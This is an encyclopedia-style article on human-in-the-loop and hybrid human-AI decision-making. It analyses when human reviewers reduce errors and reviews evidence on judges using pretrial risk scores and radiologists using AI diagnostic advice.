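# Human-in-the-loop and hybrid human-AI decision-making

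## What it means to keep a person in the loop

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, a machine produces a prediction, a recommendation or a proposed action, and a person must act before it takes effect. It is the best-known form of hybrid decision-making, the wider practice of dividing a decision between people and AI systems. Hospitals, courts, lenders and armies use versions of it, often because a law or policy requires it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, note that over forty government policies in the United States require human involvement in, or oversight of, algorithmic decisions. The usual reason for involving a person is safety, on the assumption that they will notice when the machine is wrong.

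Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall, and an AI tool examines a scan of her head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that she has a haemorrhage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also uses this example. A radiologist is in the loop if no diagnosis goes out until they have looked at the scan and signed off. A clinician is on the loop if the tool sends its own results to the ward while the clinician watches them and can stop or correct one. A hospital committee is over the loop if it chooses which patients the tool covers, sets the probability at which the tool raises an alarm, and checks each month how many bleeds the tool missed. Its members set goals, limits and resources and review results in aggregate, without seeing the individual patient.

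An important difference between these roles is what happens when the person does nothing. If a radiologist is in the loop, the result waits for their review. A clinician on the loop has to intervene to stop a result from going out as the machine produced it, so a lapse of attention has the same effect as approval. A committee that sets the alarm level never sees the patient, but its choice may determine her diagnosis months later.

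Writers use these labels differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price count anyone who can intervene in a single decision as "in the loop", including many people whom others would describe as "on the loop". "Over the loop" has no settled official name. The closest is "human-in-command", which appears alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

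The idea of a loop comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites an early diagram of remotely operated machines, in which a sensor informs a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the motor changes what the sensor picks up next. An operator who monitors and reprograms the controller is literally part of this loop. The phrase then spread through several fields, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three lineages. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In weapons, the person authorises consequential acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that need no human input. In machine learning, people label examples or rate outputs to improve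 a model.

That last sense is a separate subject because, although it describes a true loop, as Wilson and colleagues grant, the loop's purpose is to teach a model, and nobody in it intervenes between an output and its effect on a patient. They also object to the metaphor for decision systems generally, because a diagnosis does not routinely flow back to all the places its information came from. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason to ask who can change what, and when, in any system described as a "loop".

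### Cases, rules and goals

The hospital's decisions about its tool vary widely in scope. Some concern a single case, such as whether a patient has a bleed. Others set a rule or threshold, such as the probability at which the tool raises an alarm. The hospital also chooses its goals, such as whether to search for bleeds at all or spend the money on finding strokes. Finally, it decides how many hours of radiologists' time to set aside, and how much compute (the chips, time and electricity that train and run AI systems).

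A radiologist who reverses one alarm changes one patient's care, whereas a committee that lowers the alarm level from 50% to 30% changes care for every later patient whose score falls between those levels. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, and systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a slow loss of accuracy over many patients and eventually retraining the model.

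The kind of decision is separate from the position of the person. People in or on the loop mostly handle single cases, and people over it mostly handle rules and goals. But if a machine proposed a new alarm level that took effect only when the committee approved it, the committee would be in the loop for that rule without any member looking at a scan.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on where one draws the loop. Crootof and her co-authors use the example of a lift. If the task is to move the car up and down on request, no person has been in the loop since lifts stopped having attendants. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger still makes most of the decisions. Regulators tend to draw the loop tightly around the final step, and so overlook the engineers who set confidence thresholds and the managers who order staff to use the system. AI agents, which use tools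 to carry out many steps without a person directing each one, make it hard to say where even a single case begins and ends, because one task may contain hundreds of small actions.

### Presence and influence

A radiologist who signs every machine-drafted report is present in every decision, but her influence is how much she changes outcomes compared with the machine working alone. She has no influence if she signs every report unchanged, and her influence is harmful if she makes correct reports wrong more often than she makes wrong ones correct. Crootof and colleagues deliberately leave effectiveness out of their definition of a human in the loop, because the law regularly puts people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do what is required of them.

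*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) tries to measure a person's influence on outcomes. It separates role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to outcomes. It uses information theory to estimate that contribution, averaged over the whole range of situations a system may meet. In this analysis the contribution is often low even when designers give the person major functions. Some operators lack the authority to act, and others receive all their information through the machine and have nothing to check it against. Even an operator with full authority to override the machine, replacing its output with another, may have little effect on the spread of outcomes. The model assumes a system that does not change over time and full knowledge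 of how both person and machine perform, conditions that few real workplaces meet, and Douer and Meyer call it an initial step. It also measures only how much the person contributes, not whether the contribution is good.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work four requirements for a person to have a useful influence: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For a radiologist, this means roughly that she can stop the report, can see the scan as well as the score, can stick to her resolutions at the end of a long shift, and wants to find errors more than she wants to clear the queue. Whoever designs the job controls most of this. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that the failures of such arrangements often lie outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid scapegoating people who could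 not have prevented them. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means. Wilson and colleagues call advertising such a person as a safeguard "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

### When review removes errors

A little arithmetic shows when a reviewer in the loop makes things better. Suppose a machine handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every output. She catches and corrects a share c of the wrong ones, which removes N × e × c errors. She also wrongly reverses a share f of the correct ones, which creates N × (1 − e) × f new errors. The total number of errors therefore falls by

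N[ec − (1 − e)f]

and review helps only if this is positive, which means

c/f > (1 − e)/e.

The left side is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the right side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. The results below are for 1,000 cases and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly reverses 3% of correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Errors, machine alone | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review | c/f needed |
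|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 99 |

Review removes 56 errors when the machine's error rate is 20%, but adds about 8 when the rate is 5%. The reviewer's c/f is still about 13, but the c/f needed to reduce errors has risen from 4 to 19 because the machine has improved. This reviewer breaks even at an error rate of about 7%. At 1%, she more than triples the number of errors. To reduce errors at that rate while still catching 40% of them, she would have to reverse fewer than about 1 in 250 correct outputs.

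The number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight because a reviewer who often overrides the machine can look vigilant while being mostly wrong. When the machine's error rate is 5%, the reviewer overrides it about 48 times in 1,000 cases, and well over half of those overrides are mistakes. A fall in errors also doesn't prove complementarity, which means that the person and machine together do better than either alone. When the machine's error rate is 20%, the pair makes 144 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with the machine's 200, but this is complementarity only if the reviewer would have made more than 144 errors working alone.

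So far a mistake is a mistake. Usually some are worse than others. Let the 1,000 cases be scans that the tool has marked clear, 50 of which hide a bleed. The reviewer finds 20 of the bleeds and sends 28 or 29 healthy patients for tests they do not need. If a missed bleed does ten times the harm of a needless test, she is plainly worth having, even though she increases the number of mistakes. In general, if an error left standing costs L and a wrong reversal costs K, the condition becomes

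c/f > (K/L) × (1 − e)/e

and in this example the bar drops from 19 to 1.9. The weights can also run the other way. If a wrong reversal costs four times as much as an error left standing, the bar at a 20% error rate rises from 4 to 16, and the same reviewer does net harm.

The harm from each kind of error should also change how she reads. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise. In this model, the best threshold for calling "signal" depends on the values of the four possible outcomes (right and wrong alarms, right and wrong all-clears). A reviewer who fears missed bleeds should call more bleeds, accepting a higher f to get a higher c. Shifting her threshold does not make her better at telling signal from noise.

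The checker's time also counts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes, at 3 minutes per lookup, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking everything then saves time only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%, assuming the checker catches every error and introduces none.

The formula's weakest point is probably that it treats c as a fixed property of the reviewer. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, so c is likely to fall just as e falls and the bar rises. Some errors also can't be caught by reviewing the output. In legal drafting, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes an invented citation, which a lawyer can look up, from a controlling precedent that the tool failed to mention. Nothing on the page points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can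 find it only by redoing the research. A radiologist who looks only at the regions the tool has highlighted has much the same problem with anything it failed to highlight.

The number of cases also matters. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency's error rate halves, but AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. One answer to the shortage of reviewers is deferral, a rule by which the machine handles some cases and passes the rest to a person. If the rule selects well, the person sees cases with a higher error rate than average, where review is more useful.

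Crootof and colleagues list other reasons for keeping a person in the loop: to treat the affected person with dignity, to have someone who answers for the result, to keep things running when the system fails, or to slow the process down. A reviewer who adds 8 errors per 1,000 might still be worth keeping for one of those reasons, but the organisation should state which one, since it is accepting more errors to keep her.

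### Automation bias, deskilling and Bainbridge's irony

Automation bias and deskilling also change c and f over time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It lowers both c and f, and the reviewer's influence shrinks towards zero as she reverses fewer results. Deskilling is the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on a machine. It is worse for accuracy than automation bias, because a reviewer who can no longer read a scan well may miss more errors, which lowers c, and also reverse more correct results, which raises f.

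The classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks that predates current AI systems. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial the human contribution may become. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But skills decay without use, and nobody can effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge called the operator's role "an impossible task" because the operator must judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, when engineers installed it because it did the job better than the operator.

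*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the same difficulty in present-day AI, since developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents, whose users must follow a rapid stream of intermediate steps while losing practice at the work. Bainbridge proposed that operators regularly take hands-on control or train on simulators, and she thought the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest spending on training. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

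## Judges who see a risk score before deciding on release

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. In some courts, the judge first sees a statistical score of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence. Judges often disagree with these scores, but it is hard to establish whether their disagreements improve the decisions.

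### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The foundation Arnold Ventures funded the development of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is among the best known of these scores. According to the *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the research organisation MDRC, the PSA uses nine factors to produce two scores, one for new crime and one for missed court dates, and a flag for any elevated risk of violence. The factors cover the defendant's criminal history, current charge and age. Race and gender are not inputs, although age correlates with race in American criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger.

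The tool is simple by the standards of current AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that the tool's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The designers then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

The judge receives the two scores, each from 1 to 6, a flag if the risk of violence is high, and a recommendation. A separate formula, the decision-making framework, produces the recommendation by combining the scores with state law and the county's own policies and resources. Defendants with identical scores could get different recommendations in different counties. The officials who set this formula are over the loop, and through it they decide how much risk justifies requiring money bail.

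A common measure of the accuracy of such scores is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Accuracy also varies by place and group. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that in this South Dakota county, the PSA predicted new arrests fairly well but was poor at predicting missed court dates. Both scores worked better for white people than for Native American people.

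### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of the 70 (20%) commit a new offence. The court's records don't show how many of the 30 in jail would have offended if released, so they can't be used to tell whether the judge improved on the score. If the judge jailed them for reasons unrelated to risk, about 6 would have offended, and the judge jailed 24 people needlessly. If the judge noticed something revealing at the hearing, perhaps 20 would have offended, and the judge improved a great deal on the score.

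Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Assuming that the jailed 30 would have behaved like the released 70 ignores whatever the judge knew. The problem also makes the reviewer formula from the previous section hard to apply to bail, because nobody can fully observe the machine's error rate. Even for released defendants, studies usually count arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend partly on police resources.

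*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) dealt with part of the problem by using a court system that assigned cases to judges at random. If a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and a lenient judge releases 80 of a comparable 100, the lenient judge's extra releases show how some of the people the strict judge jailed would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions.

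Researchers trained a machine-learning model, more elaborate than the PSA, and simulated its release decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the simulation, the model's decisions cut either crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, probably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency from case to case.

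This is good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes. But no judge in the study saw the model's predictions, so it can't show what judges do with advice they are free to reject.

### Randomising the score in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided the PSA and its recommendation at a random half of first hearings. The same official therefore saw the score in some cases and not in others. These officials were court commissioners, though most of the research papers call them judges. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the score, so the trial tested the effect of giving it to them as well as to the commissioner.

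The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit, and cash bail. This choice doesn't fully determine who is released, because some defendants pay the bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons, such as a request from immigration officials to hold them.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count two kinds of mistake. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new offence, or require cash bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Court records show only the first kind, because they can't show what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

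Randomisation gets around this because it makes the two groups of defendants alike. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and X of them would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows X, but apart from chance it is the same in both groups. If the judge, working without the score, gives signature bonds to 600 of these people, then X − 600 face needless bail. If the judge gives signature bonds to 620 of them when the score is available, X − 620 do. The score has spared 20 people needless bail, whatever X is. In general, it changes the total cost of mistakes by

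ΔB − ℓΔG

where ΔB is the change in the number of people who get a signature bond and offend, ΔG is the change in the number who get one and do not offend, and ℓ is the harm of one needless bail compared with one offence after a signature bond. A negative total means that the score helped.

The method assumes that defendants do not behave differently because they know the judge saw a score, and that seeing scores at some hearings does not change how the judge decides the others. The second assumption seems shakier, since a judge might learn from the scores. The researchers used only first arrests to make it more credible.

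The county never let the score decide by itself, but researchers can work out what it would have recommended in every case. When the score recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the defendant's later behaviour shows whether cash bail would have been needless. If the judge set cash bail against the score's recommendation of a signature bond, researchers can't know how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Because of these cases, which were fewer than 10% of the total, the comparison between judge and score gives a range instead of a single figure.

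Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and present their results as interim. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Judge without score (943 cases) | Judge with score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
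| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the score about 70% of the time without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement to about 75.5%, a net change of roughly one decision in 18. Reporting only the 75.5% would make the score look far more influential than it was. The judge's use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% of cases without the score to 25.6% with it, even though the score recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases.

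The score did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes, either overall or for any of the racial and gender groups examined. It also did not clearly help the judge choose which recommendations to reject. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect on decisions, but it found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men rated as risky.

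Used alone, the score would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, especially on non-white defendants. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on ℓ, the harm of one needless bail relative to that of one offence after a signature bond. For new crime, the data favour the judge working without the score if ℓ is at least 1.78. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives a similar threshold of 1.63 for missed court dates, but only 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds the comparison is ambiguous, and it does not favour the score at any value tested. The paper's summary, that replacing the judge with the score gives worse results, is therefore slightly overstated for new crime if the two mistakes count equally.

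Some of the gap may also come from the county's formula. A formula that recommends cash bail for more than a third of defendants will usually recommend it needlessly more often than a judge who sets it for a quarter, even if both rank defendants by risk equally well. Officials could reduce this by raising the risk level at which the formula recommends bail.

The researchers also looked for the cases where showing the score would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. This rule led to only about one fewer mistaken decision per 100 cases than never showing the score.

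A large language model did no better as a replacement for the judge. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the same facts that go into the PSA, and it also recommended far more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. Newer models could perform differently, although any model given only those facts would still lack information about what happened at the hearing.

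### Why crime and jail time did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, reached much the same conclusion from the full data. Commissioners moved towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when commissioners had the score, and the share given bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with scores committed new offences, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

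Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons, but say that neither is certain. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well, because people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would have got into trouble on a signature bond but not under a condition such as low cash bail, and the other 95% would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

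If that estimate is right, even a perfect score could have prevented very little crime in Dane County. The estimate also weakens Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition of a correct decision, which counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them. They acknowledge that a better test might compare what the defendant would do under each decision, but this requires stronger assumptions. The judge's choice would still matter to the defendant, who has to find the money or stay in jail if the judge sets cash bail.

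Older studies of risk scores look more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The randomised trial deserves more weight, though it covers only one county and one tool.

Dane County extended the score before the results were in. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in a county memo titled *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a score from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results four years later. Its *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow.

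### What judges know when they override

Judges have information that the score lacks, but it helps only if they can tell which parts of it are predictive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo, neither of which is an input to the PSA. But a hearing also exposes the judge to irrelevant cues, such as the defendant's demeanour, and fatigue may also affect the judge's decision.

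Some judges apparently outperform an algorithm when they override its recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), which used random case assignment to examine these overrides and found that a subset of the judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. Adding these facts to a model of the judges' decisions improved its predictions for the stronger judges and worsened them for the weaker ones.

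The stronger judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did not predict misconduct particularly well, though they may look like a sign of flight risk. With so few judges, this evidence is only suggestive, but it implies that part of the stronger judges' advantage came from facts already in the file. If a county added those facts to its score, judges would have an advantage only when they used information that isn't recorded.

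Other research gives less reason to trust judges' use of extra information. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule using only two factors best fit the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. An older study found that judges who claimed to weigh many considerations relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data used by Kleinberg and colleagues and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where such mistakes occurred did better than leaving every case to the judges. Letting it decide every case gave ambiguous results, which depended on how one weighed the possible harms. This supports a form of deferral in which the algorithm decides the cases that judges are known to handle badly.

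A score's influence can also fade. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Judges used it at sentencing, where they had more to consider than they do at a bail hearing. They frequently departed from its recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tool's effect on their decisions shrank over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

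Judges regained influence over sentencing as they relied less on the tool, but their decisions did not necessarily improve. When they departed from its recommendations, they tended to give more lenient sentences to some offenders, depending on age, marital status and employment, and longer sentences to Black offenders. The racial pattern may reflect bias. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the tool, they would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. However, the simulation assumes that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score, so it doesn't account for anything else the judges knew.

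### Aims other than accuracy

A judge whose override looks like a bad prediction may have had an aim other than predicting risk. At sentencing, judges can properly consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk, so sending a low-risk offender to prison does not show that the judge misjudged the risk. Bail studies are easier to interpret where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, as it did in the data used by Kleinberg and colleagues.

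Even then, no statistical method can determine how much risk justifies detention. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of offending and still disagree about whether to release him, because one worries more about new victims and the other about jailing people who would have done nothing wrong. The analysis of Dane County allows for such disagreement by varying ℓ, but it leaves out other conditions that commissioners can impose, such as drug testing and monitoring.

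Imai (2025), in a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, observed that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable", even when human decisions are worse than they could be. That is a reason to keep the judge, but it does less to justify the score. Dane County began looking into risk scores partly because of concerns about racial disparities, but the trial found that the score brought no improvement in racial fairness, time in jail or crime.

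## Doctors who see a machine's answer before diagnosing

Medical decisions are easier to check than decisions to jail a defendant, because a court never learns what the defendant would have done if released. A researcher can show a doctor an old scan, record her diagnosis, show her a machine's answer, record her diagnosis again, and compare all three with an expert panel's diagnosis or the result of a later test. The researcher can then count how often the doctor rejects a wrong answer from the machine and how often she fixes her own mistake after seeing a right one.

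Here the doctor in the loop judges the same patient as the machine, whose answer is only advice. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) disputes hospitals' common assumption that such a second opinion can only reduce errors.

### What complementarity requires

A tool that makes a doctor more accurate may still be more accurate alone than the two are together, in which case the pair falls short of complementarity. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out what the pair needs to be more accurate than either member alone. Suppose the doctor reconsiders only when she and the machine disagree. If the diagnosis is yes or no, one of them must be right, and four outcomes are possible. Each letter stands for a share of all cases.

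| | Doctor right, machine wrong | Doctor wrong, machine right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor keeps her answer | A | B |
| Doctor switches to the machine's answer | C | D |

The pair's accuracy exceeds the machine's by A − B and the doctor's by D − C. (A − B equals the fall in errors in the reviewer formula, ec − (1 − e)f.) Complementarity requires both differences to be positive, so the doctor must be right more often than wrong when she overrules the machine, and the machine must be right more often than wrong when she defers to it. If she sometimes abandons an answer on which both agreed, the full condition has an extra term for those cases.

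In practice this depends on three things. The doctor usually needs information that the machine lacks, such as the patient's history, which can help her be right when the machine is wrong. This isn't strictly necessary, because two readers of the same image can notice different things. The doctor and the machine must also make mistakes on different cases, and the doctor must be able to tell when to trust the machine's answer over her own.

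The overlap between the doctor's errors and the model's limits how accurate the pair can be. In an example from Amoei and colleagues, a hospital checks 1,000 cases and finds that only the doctor is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15. Someone who always chose the right answer when either gave it would make only the 15 shared errors, compared with 95 for the doctor alone and 75 for the model alone. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, so an overlap of 15 is about twice what chance predicts.

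Doctors and AI are likely to make some of the same errors because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite a software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also cite a study of mammograms in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. But they cite a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other.

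They propose that each hospital measure the overlap before it buys a tool and, for example, reject any tool whose overlap exceeds 1.2 times the chance level. This seems too strict as a test of usefulness, because the tool in their own example fails even though there are 140 cases that one party gets right and the other gets wrong. The test also needs a great many cases. By their calculation, a pair with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

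Even a small overlap doesn't help a doctor who can't tell which cases the machine gets wrong. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues, which shows that a rule for combining two opinions can't generally beat both if it uses only their overall accuracy. For example, knowing that a machine is right 96% of the time doesn't help a doctor identify the 4% of cases it gets wrong.

### Radiologists with a more accurate machine

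*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on all three conditions. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the image. At other times they also saw the machine's probability for each chest condition, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The machine had only the image. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

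The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history, which the machine lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. A statistical formula that combined the radiologist's estimate with the machine's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. When they saw the machine's probabilities, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the machine's and took 4% longer, but on average they were no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the machine was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. These gains were offset by losses when the machine was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent.

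To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log(final odds) = b × (strength of the machine's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

A person who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the machine's evidence much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the machine's evidence should multiply those odds by 6. Her final estimate should be 60%, but with the estimated weights it is about 32%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

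Radiologists do worse with the machine's help when they make a second mistake, treating its estimate as independent of their own when both rest on the same X-ray. Giving good advice too little weight doesn't cause this harm, because it still moves their estimates in the right direction. Suppose a radiologist has already taken account of a faint shadow, and the machine gives a 30% chance of disease because of the same shadow. That figure may add nothing, or may even be a reason to worry less. But 30% can be well above the usual rate of the disease, so she takes it as new evidence and raises her estimate. When the machine's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

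The experiment used an algorithm published in 2019, and the radiologists saw only fifty worked examples of its output beforehand. They might use it better with more practice. About 48% of them became more accurate with the advice, and later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found larger gains among radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation neglect was measured as an average over advice that was mostly good. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice show how strongly it can mislead doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

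| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they compare right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so they combine the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product that a hospital would buy, and wrong suggestions planted by researchers may differ from those a real system makes.

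A smaller experiment does include readings without advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings in each group, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, and the mammogram results suggest that it doesn't.

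The problem is older than current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier mammogram research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. Amoei and colleagues report a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of AI literacy training.

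It is harder to tell how often this happens in hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic error. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's diagnosis may have depended partly on who was on duty.

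### Forming one's own view first

One proposed remedy is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the machine's. This is a cognitive forcing technique, meaning one that makes people think a case through instead of accepting the first answer offered.

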